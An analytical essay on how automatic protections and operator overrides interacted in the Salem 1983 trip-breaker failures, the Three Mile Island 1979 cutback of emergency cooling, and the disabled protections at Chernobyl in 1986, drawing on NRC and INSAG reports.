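Public Service Electric & Gas then ran Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor on the Delaware River. On 22 February 1983, the reactor was at 20 per cent power during a routine start-up when the water in a steam generator fell below the setpoint. The logic sent a trip signal, but both breakers stayed closed, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the plant's event reports. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, and the rods fell.

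The company investigated why the operators had tripped the reactor but did not notice that both breakers had failed. It then restarted the reactor with the same breakers.

On 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power during another start-up, the water level in a steam generator again fell too low and both breakers again stayed closed. This time the operators took about 30 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a report on the NRC's follow-up. On 26 February, staff looked more closely at the computer's printout from the 22nd and realised for the first time that the automatic trip had failed that day too, the NRC found.

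The operators' speed on the 22nd helped to hide the fault. The reactor was off within seconds, as it would have been after a successful automatic trip, and only the order of events in the printout showed that the operators had shut it down. When operators back up an automatic system this well, someone has to check afterwards which of them shut the reactor down. Otherwise the plant can return to service with a faulty automatic trip and depend on the operators alone.

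Neither failure damaged the reactor, which was producing a fraction of its normal heat. At full power, a reactor that loses its feedwater and does not trip can boil its steam generators nearly dry within a minute or two. The water around the core then heats up and expands, and the pressure may rise faster than the relief valves can release it. A trip after thirty seconds would probably still have been soon enough at full power, but with a much smaller safety margin.

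The Christian Science Monitor reported in *A-panel reports on failure at plant in New Jersey* (1983) that the NRC called the two failures the most significant events for reactor safety since Three Mile Island. Company executives blamed an inexperienced operator and their own review procedure for missing the first failure. That may explain why it went unnoticed for three days, but it does not explain why the breakers stuck.

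### Why both breakers stuck

The NRC concluded that the undervoltage devices on both breakers had worn badly because of improper maintenance. The devices lost voltage as designed, but their mechanical parts did not open the breakers. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, by What is Nuclear, lists the lack of an adequate preventive maintenance programme and poor handling of the manufacturer's technical information among the causes.

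The breakers had failed from time to time before, most recently on 9 January 1983, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. Workers then treated them with an unapproved lubricant, which may have thickened and made them stick. Other plants had also reported cases in which one breaker of a pair failed. These cases were evidence that this type of breaker tended to stick, but they were easy to read as proof that the design worked, because the second breaker opened each time and the reactor still tripped.

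If each breaker had failed independently once in 1,000 demands, both would have failed together once in a million, and the chance of this happening on two particular demands in a row would have been one in a trillion. At Salem, both breakers failed on two demands in a row within four days. A shared cause is the only reasonable explanation. The voting logic could not prevent this, because however many sensors correctly detected the low level, their signals all went to the same two worn breakers.

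The manual trip worked because the operators' switch also sent current to a second electromagnet on each breaker, the shunt coil, which opened the latch directly and did not depend on the worn parts. By the usual reasoning, the shunt coil is the less safe design because it needs power to act. Had the designers connected the manual switch only to the undervoltage coil, the operators would still have had the authority to trip the reactor, but the switch would not have worked. They would then have had to cut power to the rod drives somewhere else, wind the rods in by motor, or add boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the water.

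The NRC let Salem restart only after the company had dealt with a list of short-term problems. It also looked into whether other plants needed the longer-term changes. On 24 March it sent its findings to every owner of a light-water plant, which uses ordinary water as coolant, with a letter titled *Transmittal of NUREG-0977 Relative to the ATWS Events at Salem Generating Station* (1983). In July it told owners of Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic trip signal to the shunt coil as well. It also told plant owners to establish the cause of every unscheduled shutdown, and whether the safety equipment had worked, before restarting.

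Some advisers wanted the NRC to go further. According to the minutes of a June meeting, J. Ebersole suggested that NRC staff examine shared failures in all reactor safety systems instead of concentrating on the trip (NRC, 1983). This was a good suggestion, because poor maintenance and the wrong lubricant can affect other equipment besides trip breakers.

### The rule on failed trips

Engineers call this kind of event an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS. An anticipated transient is a disturbance expected during a plant's lifetime, such as a loss of feedwater. The NRC had studied the problem for more than a decade before Salem, and in June 1984 it issued section 50.62, which requires plants to have equipment for dealing with a failed trip. The eCFR publishes the rule as *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*.

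| Type of reactor | Equipment required |
|---|---|
| All pressurised water reactors | Automatic start of the auxiliary feedwater pumps and shutdown of the turbine, independent of the normal trip system |
| Pressurised water reactors by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | Also a second, different system for cutting power to the rods |
| Boiling water reactors | A second way of triggering rod insertion, automatic shutdown of the recirculation pumps, and a system for injecting boron |

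The equipment for pressurised water reactors limits the damage if the control rods stay out of the core. Shutting down the turbine stops it from drawing steam, so the water in the steam generators lasts longer, and the auxiliary pumps add more water. In a boiling water reactor, stopping the recirculation pumps lets more steam bubbles collect in the core. Bubbles slow neutrons less effectively than water does, so the power falls.

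The rule does not require a second automatic trip system at Westinghouse plants, even though Salem is one. The NRC reasoned that these plants could better withstand the rise in pressure, so a second system would add too little safety for its cost. The automatic connection to the shunt coil already dealt with the fault at Salem, but it works on the same two breakers, and neither coil can open a breaker whose main contacts have jammed.

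The rule also requires independence only for equipment after the sensors. The backup may use the same sensors as the normal trip, so a fault that makes them all read too high could defeat both. Requiring separate sensors would close this gap, but plants would have to install and maintain more instruments, and sensors already benefit from voting among several channels.

The rule lets operators decide whether to inject boron at some older boiling water reactors. Injection must start automatically at plants with construction permits from after 26 July 1984, and at older plants that already had this feature. Boron shuts the reactor down even if every rod is stuck, but cleaning it out afterwards keeps the plant off line and costs a great deal of money. An operator who isn't sure that the trip has failed therefore has a reason to wait, just when waiting is most dangerous. Automatic injection avoids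 this hesitation, but will occasionally put boron into a reactor that didn't need it.

### Which editions apply

The NRC last amended the rule on failed trips in 2007, and the rule was still in force in August 2026. The newest edition of IEEE 603 is from 2018 (IEEE, 2018), but American law refers to older editions. The requirements depend on a plant's age, as the NRC explained in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025).

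| Plant | What its protection system must meet |
|---|---|
| Construction permit before 1971 | The plant's original licensing basis, or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Construction permit from 1971 to May 1999 | The older standard IEEE 279, or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Application since 13 May 1999 | IEEE 603-1991 |

Salem Unit 1 received its construction permit in 1968, so it may still rely on its original licensing basis.

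In December 2025, the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition for new applications and for changes to existing plants. Until it issues a final rule, the 1991 edition remains the legal standard. The main addition would be a clause on common-cause failure. Only the clause's first sentence would be binding. It requires designers to address shared failures that could defeat a safety system, but does not specify a method. They could install a second system of a different kind, or use a risk analysis to argue that the failure is too unlikely or too mild to need one.

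That flexibility is reasonable for digital systems, where two different sets of software may be expensive and introduce new faults. But it relies on estimating how often supposedly separate equipment will fail together, and before 1983 such an estimate for Salem's breakers would probably have been far too low.

Larger changes may follow. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise all its regulations. One of the resulting proposals, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let plants deviate from the general design criteria, which include the basic requirements for protection systems, without asking for an exemption. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a second proposal, from September 2026, that covers both existing and new plants. It would loosen the licensing of control-room staff and change how the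 NRC imposes new requirements on plants already in service, as it did with the rule on failed trips. Neither overhaul was final by late October, when the NRC completed its first major change to the reactor rules under the order. That change lets applicants use test data from government reactor projects, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*.

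## Three Mile Island 1979: operators cut back the emergency cooling

At Salem, the operators made up for an automatic trip that failed. At Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the trip worked, but a valve stuck open and the reactor began losing water. Emergency cooling started automatically. About two and a half minutes later, the operators cut it back because they thought the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity reached people outside the plant.

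### Heat, pressure and water level

Unit 2 was a pressurised water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. Before the trip, it was running at 97 per cent of full power and producing about 2,700 megawatts of heat. Just after the trip, the fuel's decay heat was about 6 per cent of that, or 160 megawatts. Two hours later it was about 1 per cent, or 27 megawatts.

Emergency cooling water can remove the core's decay heat by boiling. Turning a kilogram of cold water into steam at the pressures involved takes about 2.7 megajoules. The plant's high-pressure injection pumps delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute, or 63 kilograms a second, enough to absorb about 170 megawatts. A flow of 100 gallons a minute could absorb only 17 megawatts, less than the core was still producing two hours after shutdown.

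In normal operation, the water around the core is at about 600°F and must not boil, so the plant keeps it at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). A tank called the pressuriser, connected to the reactor's pipework, controls the pressure. It holds water with steam above it. Heaters make more steam to raise the pressure, and a cold spray condenses steam to lower it. The steam also cushions changes in pressure. If the tank fills with water, which operators call "going solid", a little extra water or heat can raise the pressure sharply, because water hardly compresses.

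The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so operators used the level in a tank called the pressuriser to judge how much water the whole system held. A relief valve on top of the tank let out steam when the pressure was too high. If it stuck open, operators could close the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe.

### From the trip to the damaged core

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. Eight days later, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) gave a preliminary chronology, which investigators later refined.

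| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–6 seconds | The relief valve opens at 2,255 psi |
| 8–12 seconds | The reactor trips automatically |
| About 13 seconds | The pressure falls to 2,205 psi, but the relief valve does not close |
| 2 minutes | High-pressure injection starts automatically at about 1,600 psi |
| 4½ minutes | An operator stops one injection pump and throttles the other to less than 100 gallons a minute |
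| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor system begins to boil |
| 8 minutes | An operator opens two valves that had kept emergency feedwater out of the steam generators |
| 1 hour 13 minutes | Operators stop two of the four reactor coolant pumps |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | Operators stop the other two |
| 1¾–2 hours | The core begins to overheat |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close the block valve |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restore full injection, but only for 18 minutes |
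| 16 hours | Operators restart a coolant pump, and a steam generator removes heat again |

In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of its capacity, at an average of 320 gallons a minute. Some of it drained through a line the operators had opened to lower the level. Full injection could have supplied three times that much, but the throttled pump could not keep up. The closed feedwater valves distracted the crew in the first minutes but made little difference to the outcome.

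For more than an hour and a half, the coolant pumps kept the core from overheating by driving a mixture of water and steam through it. This meant the operators could probably have saved the core by restoring injection within about 95 minutes of cutting it back. As the steam increased, the pumps shook violently. The operators feared the shaking would break the pumps and switched them off, as their training required.

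The operators expected natural circulation to take over, with hot water rising from the core, cooling in the steam generators and sinking back. But steam in the pipes blocked the flow. The remaining water settled in the vessel and boiled away until the top of the core was dry. The fuel's zirconium casing then reacted with the steam, which produced hydrogen and more heat.

Closing the block valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water, and the operators left injection low for almost another hour. By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was probably above the water, and parts of it reached at least 3,500°F.

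### Why the decision seemed right

The pressuriser gauge showed a high level because the leak was at the top of the tank. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam, which takes up much more space, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser. The level therefore rose while the system was losing water, and within minutes the gauge was off the top of its scale. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the injection, later testified that the rising level had convinced him that too much water was being injected and that the system would soon "go solid", meaning fill completely with water.

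His training had taught him to prevent that. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the plant's training met the NRC's standard and that its candidates scored above the national average in licensing tests. The training was still inadequate for this accident because the standard allowed a shallow understanding of reactor safety. Another crew would therefore probably not have done much better.

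The operators also thought that the relief valve had closed. According to the NRC's summary of the accident, the instruments indicated that it had. The light on the panel showed only whether the valve had electric power to hold it open, not its actual position. When the power went off, so did the light, although the valve was still open.

Other evidence also pointed to a leak, but each piece could be explained without one. One procedure required operators to close the block valve if the drain pipe below the relief valve reached 130°F. The pipe had often been close to 200°F because a valve leaked slightly, so the shift supervisor thought readings of around 230°F came from heat left over after the relief valve had opened briefly. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made the important ones harder to notice.

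The most useful evidence was the combination of pressure and temperature. Together they determine the subcooling margin, which is the difference between the water's temperature and its boiling point at the current pressure. The pressures and temperatures below come from the NRC's chronology, and the boiling points come from standard steam tables.

| Time | Pressure (psi) | Water temperature (°F) | Boiling point (°F) | Margin (°F) |
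|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2,147 | 611 | 646 | 35 |
| 6 minutes | 1,350 | 584 | 584 | None |
| 20–60 minutes | 1,015 | 550 | 548 | None |

Once the margin to boiling had gone, a high level in the pressuriser was no longer evidence that the reactor was full. Anyone with a steam table could have worked out the margin, but the control room did not display it. Frederick acted about a minute before the boiling began, so even a good display would at first have shown him only that the margin was shrinking fast.

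### The warning from Toledo

Operators at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor had already made the same mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, and the operators stopped injection because the pressuriser level was high. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage.

Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, saw how much worse it could have been. Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, warned colleagues that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. He proposed that operators stop high-pressure injection only under one of two conditions:

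- low-pressure injection had been delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could for 10 minutes
- the pressure was back to normal, at 2,200 or 2,250 psi depending on the plant, and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than normal

At 2,200 psi and 605°F, one of the normal temperatures Dunn gave, water is about 45 degrees below boiling. Neither condition held at Three Mile Island when Frederick cut back the pumps 13 months later. The rule might have corrected the operators, but it had not reached them. A manager in the department that advised the company's customers had asked whether following it might make the system go solid, the same fear that misled the operators, and the rule was delayed because nobody had settled the question.

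### What the inquiries concluded

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the operators' actions were the main reason a minor fault became a serious accident. It also blamed their training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the injection pumps on, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience for the plant's owner.

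The NRC's own investigators had similarly concluded that August that the emergency cooling would most likely have prevented the core damage if the operators had let it work. But they were reluctant to blame only this crew, because operators at other plants also believed that avoiding a solid system took priority over almost everything else. A separate NRC inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 and put more of the blame on how the industry and the NRC managed safety.

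The claim that injection would have saved the core is well supported. The pumps could supply far more water than the system was losing, and boiling that water could carry away all the decay heat. Water would have filled the pressuriser and poured out through the stuck valve, contaminating the inside of the reactor building, but the fuel would have stayed covered.

The operators used their authority over the emergency cooling badly, but the plant's design also contributed to the accident. The designers had given them that authority along with a misleading valve light and no direct measurement of the water in the reactor vessel.

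### Conditions for ending injection

In the bulletin of 5 April, the NRC told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. If low pressure had started high-pressure injection, operators could stop it only under one of two sets of conditions. Under the first, the two low-pressure pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes. Under the second, injection had run for 20 minutes and the water throughout the main pipes was at least 50°F below boiling. If that margin later fell below 50°F, operators had to restart injection.

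At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling had run at full flow for only two and a half minutes when Frederick cut it back, so the rule would have forbidden his action even before the water boiled.

The general ban on overrides lasted little more than two weeks in its original form. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), sent to Westinghouse plants on 14 April, allowed an override if continuing the safety action would make the plant unsafe. A week later, *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added the same exception for Babcock & Wilcox plants, giving a threat to the reactor vessel as an example. Sudden cooling strains the vessel's steel and makes it more brittle, and high pressure adds to the strain, so too much injection can be dangerous as well as too little.

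The Westinghouse bulletin also corrected a fault in some plants' automatic equipment. The equipment started injection only when the pressuriser had both low pressure and a low water level. Its designers had relied on the same misleading level gauge as the operators at Three Mile Island. In a similar accident, the level would have been high, so the equipment might not have started injection at all. The NRC told the plants to set the equipment to start injection on low pressure alone, and told operators to start it by hand if the equipment did not.

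### Displays and procedures

In April 1979, the NRC's safety advisers recommended that operators always have a display warning them when the water was approaching its boiling point. They noted that existing pressure and temperature instruments could supply the data. The NRC attached the recommendation to its bulletin of 21 April and later required such displays, along with an indicator of whether relief valves were actually open.

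Procedures also changed after the accident. Previously, operators usually had to identify what had gone wrong and then follow the procedure for that event. If they mistook a leak for an ordinary shutdown, they followed the wrong instructions. Under symptom-based procedures, operators respond to the plant's condition, such as a loss of subcooling margin, without first finding the cause.

A March 1981 Babcock & Wilcox guideline in the NRC's records had separate cooldown procedures for a reactor whose water was at boiling point, one that depended on injection for cooling, and one whose core had already lost adequate cooling. A 1982 guideline, also in the NRC's records, included corrective action for water that was too close to boiling (an inadequate subcooling margin).

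The cause still matters in some accidents. The 1981 guideline kept a section for a broken steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water into the steam system. Operators then need to lower the reactor's pressure to slow the leak and to know which steam generator to isolate. Symptom-based procedures also depend on the instruments that measure the symptoms, so a faulty thermometer can mislead a crew even if it follows the procedures perfectly.

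### Locking the operators out

An interlock could have kept the injection pumps running until the NRC's conditions were met. The best argument for one is that it does not depend on the crew's diagnosis. The crew at Three Mile Island had a written instruction that should have led them to close the block valve, but they explained away the temperature that called for it. A tired or confused crew can explain away a subcooling margin too, perhaps by deciding that the display is faulty.

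A simple timer would not have been enough. After a 20-minute block on the controls, the operators would still have seen a high level and could have cut back the pumps with the valve still open. The interlock would have to measure the margin itself, but a false low reading could then keep injection running after it was no longer needed.

Operators also need to stop injection that starts when there is no leak. The pressuriser at a plant like this has room for roughly 5,000 gallons above its normal water level, and the pumps could fill it well within 20 minutes, even with their lower flow at high pressure. They could then push water out through the relief and safety valves, which might stick open and cause a loss of water. The safety valves have no block valves to stop the flow. The NRC's 20-minute rule avoided this problem because it applied only when low pressure had started the injection,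 but someone still had to decide whether the low pressure was real.

The danger to the vessel was also real. In March 1978, at Rancho Seco, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in California, a worker dropped a light bulb into a control panel and cut the power to many instruments. Excess feedwater cooled the reactor by about 300°F in just over an hour, while injection helped keep the pressure high. An interlock that forced the crew to keep injecting could have increased the strain on the vessel's steel.

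Engineers' understanding of the right action was also changing quickly. In April 1979 the NRC wanted at least some coolant pumps to keep running during injection, because stopping them had led to the core damage at Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox's *Revised Operating Guidelines for RC Pumps Upon Receipt of ESFAS Actuation* (1979), a letter to plant owners that July, reported new calculations showing that this could be dangerous for leaks through holes of about 0.025 to 0.2 square feet. Running pumps can drive more water out through such a hole. If they then fail when the system is full of steam, too little water may be left to cover the core. The NRC soon told operators to stop the pumps as soon as low pressure triggered injection, while there was still plenty of water. The NRC could reverse a written instruction within four months, but plants would have had to rebuild a new interlock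 that enforced it.

These objections are strong enough to reject a complete lockout, but they do not require leaving everything to the operators. Operators still need a way to end protective actions that run to completion. The plant could let them stop injection but restart it automatically if the subcooling margin disappeared, instead of relying on them to notice. At Three Mile Island, such equipment would have restored full flow about a minute after Frederick cut it back. He could have throttled the pumps again, but only by overriding a second automatic start while the panel showed the reason for it.

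## Chernobyl 1986: which protections were disabled and what difference it made

The operators at Three Mile Island cut back a protective action that was working. On 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

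The crew had disconnected or altered several protections in the twelve hours before the accident, and many people still give this as the cause. The main evidence comes from two reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that August. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, draws on later Soviet investigations and reprints two of their reports. One was by a commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had moved to the Soviet nuclear regulator.

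### Steam, xenon and the reactivity margin

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows up through about 1,660 separate fuel channels in a block of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. The graphite slows the neutrons so they can split more uranium, and the water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, steam takes its place, more neutrons survive and the power rises, which makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void effect, "void" being their term for a steam bubble. In American boiling water reactors, steam bubbles lower the power.

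Reactivity measures how strongly a chain reaction is growing or dying away, and is zero when the power is steady. About 0.5 per cent of the neutrons in this reactor, a share known as β, appear some seconds after the fissions that produced them. If reactivity is positive but below β, the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons to grow, which slows it enough for control rods to act. Above β, it can grow without them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

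According to INSAG-7, in an RBMK that had been running for a long time, each 1 per cent of the coolant's volume that turned to steam added 0.020 to 0.025 per cent of reactivity. Turning all of it to steam would therefore add 2 to 2.5 per cent, or 4β to 5β. The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise to only 2β and then fall until the reactor shut itself down.

Hotter fuel reduces reactivity, and at high power this normally outweighed the reactivity added by steam. The test at Chernobyl took place at 6 per cent of full power, and INSAG-1 noted that the fuel effect did not outweigh the steam effect below about 20 per cent.

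Xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, forms over several hours from iodine that fission leaves in the fuel. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon as fast as it forms. When operators reduce the power, the iodine keeps producing xenon but fewer neutrons destroy it, so the operators have to pull control rods out to keep the reactor running.

The operating reactivity margin measured how much of the control rods remained in the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. Chernobyl's rules called for 26 to 30 at steady full power. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue. At 15, they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

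### Rods that could add power

Most of the 211 rods had graphite attached below the neutron-absorbing section. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose at first. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so clearing the water took about three seconds. Inserting the rods fully took 18 seconds, compared with about two at an American plant like Salem.

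The danger came when nearly all the rods started from the top together. Soviet calculations after the accident showed that a shutdown strongly reduced reactivity when the margin was 30 rods' worth in the core. With a margin of 15, it reduced reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds, and with 7 it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

The margin was also a poor guide to where the rods were, and INSAG-7 criticises it for this reason. Fifteen rods fully inserted and the rest fully withdrawn would have met the limit, while leaving most of the rods in the worst position for a shutdown.

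Engineers had found the fault in 1983, during the start-up of another RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The chief designer told the plants he intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody put this into the operating rules, and it might not have been enough. If inserted only half a metre into the 7-metre-high core, the other 61 rods would have amounted to about four fully inserted rods. Steinberg's commission calculated that the proposal would have permitted a margin of three to five rods.

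### The turbine test

When a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply, its diesel generators need time to start. A heavy turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and the RBMK's designers wanted to use its remaining energy to run cooling pumps until the diesels started. In a 1982 trial at Unit 3, the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a successful test, and further tests with modified equipment followed in 1984 and 1985.

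For the 1986 test, staff planned to shut off the steam to one turbine and let the turbine power four of the reactor's eight main pumps as it slowed down. They scheduled the test for the end of a planned shutdown for maintenance. The table combines the two Soviet chronologies in INSAG-7.

| Time | Event | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin reducing power | 31 |
| 07:10 | The reactor is at about half power | 13.2 |
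| 14:00 | Staff disconnect the emergency core cooling. The grid controller in Kyiv asks the plant to postpone the test | |
| 15:20 | The reactor is still at about half power | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the power reduction | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | During a change of automatic control system, power falls from 500 to 30 megawatts | |
| About 00:43 | Operators block the trip that acts when both turbines stop | |
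| 01:03 | Power is steady at 200 megawatts. Operators start a seventh main pump, and an eighth four minutes later | |
| 01:22:30 | The computer stores a full set of reactor data | About 8 |
| 01:23:04 | Operators shut off steam to the turbine, and the test begins | |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the AZ-5 shutdown button | |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show that power is too high and rising too fast | |
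| 01:23:49 | An alarm shows high pressure around the fuel channels, a sign that at least one has burst | |
| About 01:24 | The control room feels severe shocks. The rods have stopped before reaching the bottom | |

The margins suggest that the nine-hour delay, which many accounts blame for the xenon, was at most partly responsible. The first power reduction had pushed the margin down to 13.2 by early morning, but it was back at 26 by the end of the delay. The second reduction, and especially the unplanned fall to 30 megawatts, caused the shortage of rods that mattered. To raise the power again as the xenon built up, the operators had to withdraw almost all the rods they had left.

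Xenon was most concentrated in the middle of the core, so the top and bottom behaved almost like two separate reactors. Power could therefore rise uncontrollably at the bottom even while the descending rods were reducing it at the top.

Steinberg's commission found no reading in the first 36 seconds of the test that required the crew or the equipment to act. The slowing pumps reduced the flow of water by 10 to 15 per cent, but the automatic controls held the power steady. Nine seconds after the operator pressed AZ-5, the rods had travelled about half of their 7 metres. By then the bursting channels had begun to lift the reactor's cover, which jammed the rods.

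### What the crew disabled

The crew changed four protections. The last row of the table covers the trips that responded directly to the reactor's power, which nobody touched.

| Protection | Who changed it and why | Did the rules allow it? | INSAG-7 on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Staff closed its valves by hand, as the test programme required, to keep its water out of the reactor's cooling circuit | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, which they had. Steinberg's commission found that it broke a different procedure | No effect |
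| Trip when both turbines stop | Operators blocked it because they wanted to take the second turbine off line with the reactor running | Yes. At such low power the rules required it | Leaving it on might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Trip on low water level in the steam drums | Operators left it set at 1,100 mm below the reference level and did not switch it to 600 mm. The logs give no reason | No, according to Steinberg's commission | No effect |
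| Turbine shutdown on low steam pressure | Operators lowered the setting from 55 to 50 kg/cm² after the pressure had fallen along with the power | Yes | No effect, according to Steinberg's commission |
| Trips on high power and fast power rise | Nobody changed them | | They signalled three seconds after the operator pressed AZ-5, too late to help |

Operators could often disable a protection by connecting a wire between two accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed this. INSAG considered that both the operators and the people who wrote the procedures took disabling protections too lightly. Its main example was the emergency cooling, which stayed disconnected for more than eleven hours, with the reactor at half power for most of that time. The crew needed it off only for the test, and did not reconnect it when the test was postponed.

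The water-level trip responded to low water in the drums, the vessels that separate steam from water after it leaves the core. It had two settings for different levels of power, and at the higher one, a low water level shut the reactor down completely. INSAG-7 is inconsistent about this trip. It accepts in one passage that the operators technically broke the rules by leaving the trip at the lower setting, but states in another that nobody disabled it.

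The designers had the operator change the settings with a manual switch. They worried that if the equipment did it automatically, a dip in the level past 600 mm during an ordinary disturbance would cause an unnecessary shutdown. Steinberg's commission thought automatic switching was feasible. In its view, the designers had put electricity production ahead of safety and relied on operators never making a mistake.

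### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

In 1986 the Soviet delegation in Vienna, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, attributed the accident to an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations by the crew. INSAG-1 largely accepted this, reporting that the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods "deliberately and in violation of rules" and had switched off important safety systems. It described the positive void effect and warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. But it did not mention that the rods could add reactivity, because the delegation had not told INSAG about this.

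Some of the rules the crew had supposedly broken did not exist. INSAG-1 reported that procedures restricted operation below 700 megawatts, but there was no such limit in April 1986. It also stated that the equivalent of at least 30 control rods had to remain in the core, but the limit that required a shutdown was 15. Both figures in INSAG-1 became limits only after the accident.

Soviet specialists knew before the Vienna meeting that the reactor's design had contributed to the accident. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, wrote to its director blaming the rods and the void effect. Later that year the institute compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and rejected all but the effect of the graphite on the rods. Steinberg told the trade magazine NEI that this review took place in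 May and June, and that the Politburo had also recognised crude errors by the designers in June. He assumes that the ministry responsible for the reactor then persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

INSAG-7 moved most of the emphasis to the design of the rods, the void effect and how the control room presented information. It also blamed a weak regulator and the failure to act on earlier warnings, including a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad. But INSAG did not withdraw its first report and still considered many of the operators' actions unsatisfactory.

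### Disabled safeguards as the cause

The crew did not cause the explosion by switching off safeguards. Emergency cooling was designed to replace water lost through a broken pipe, but no pipe had broken before the power surge, and the plant's records show no signal that would have started the system even if it had been connected. The pressure setting protected the turbine. The trips most relevant to a runaway, on high power and fast power rise, were in service but gave their signals only after the shutdown had begun.

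The claim is partly true if it also covers the rods. A shutdown system needs rods that start absorbing neutrons as soon as they move, and the crew had withdrawn nearly all of them too far out to do so. INSAG-7 points out that this would have weakened the shutdown even without the faulty graphite design. The operators had therefore disabled the plant's most important protection, but they did it with the ordinary controls while trying to keep the reactor running, and no indicator showed them that it was disabled.

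### Whether an automatic trip would have helped

INSAG-1 judged that the automatic trip on loss of both turbines would have saved the reactor if the crew had not blocked it, but the trip would probably have destroyed the reactor at the beginning of the test. It would have acted when the operators shut off the steam at 01:23:04, 36 seconds before anyone pressed AZ-5, and dropped the same rods from almost the same positions. Half a minute before the test began, the reactivity margin was about 8 rods, and with so few rods in the core, a shutdown added power however it started.

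INSAG's conclusion that the water-level trip made no difference is less certain than its conclusion about the turbines. The plant's records show the level passing the 600 mm setting at 00:34 and five more times up to 01:18. With that setting, the reactor would have tripped at 00:34, when its power was very low and the operators had only recently begun to withdraw more rods. It is hard to tell what would have happened then. Steinberg's commission suspected that the shutdown system had been unusable without damage to the core since about 00:30, but wanted further studies to confirm it. Nobody had calculated how the power was distributed in the core during that hour.

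A trip on the reactivity margin would have had a better chance. If it had acted at 15, the rods would have reduced reactivity from the start, though only weakly. It would also have tripped the reactor on the morning of 25 April, when the computer showed 13.2, and there would have been no test that night. That reading was probably too low, because the program had left out 12 of the automatic control rods. The trip might have been spurious, the kind of interruption the designers wanted to avoid.

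### A limit left to people

A low margin did not trip the reactor or set off an alarm, and the margin was hard to check. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to process some 4,000 measurements. The designers had intended it for adjusting the power distribution during steady running. An operator who did not want to wait could read the positions of the partly inserted rods, correct each one for an uneven scale and add them up. But INSAG-7 notes that at low power the operator might already have to make up to 1,000 control adjustments an hour.

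Nobody in the control room knew that the margin was 8. The computer stored the necessary data at 01:22:30 but did not calculate the margin then. Investigators later took the magnetic tape to the Smolensk plant, which had similar equipment, and calculated it there.

The operators knew, or should have known, that the margin was shrinking. But the rules presented it as a way to keep the power evenly spread through a very large core. They did not explain that the margin also affected the strength of the void effect and determined whether the shutdown system would work. They did not even list it among the important quantities to control at every power level.

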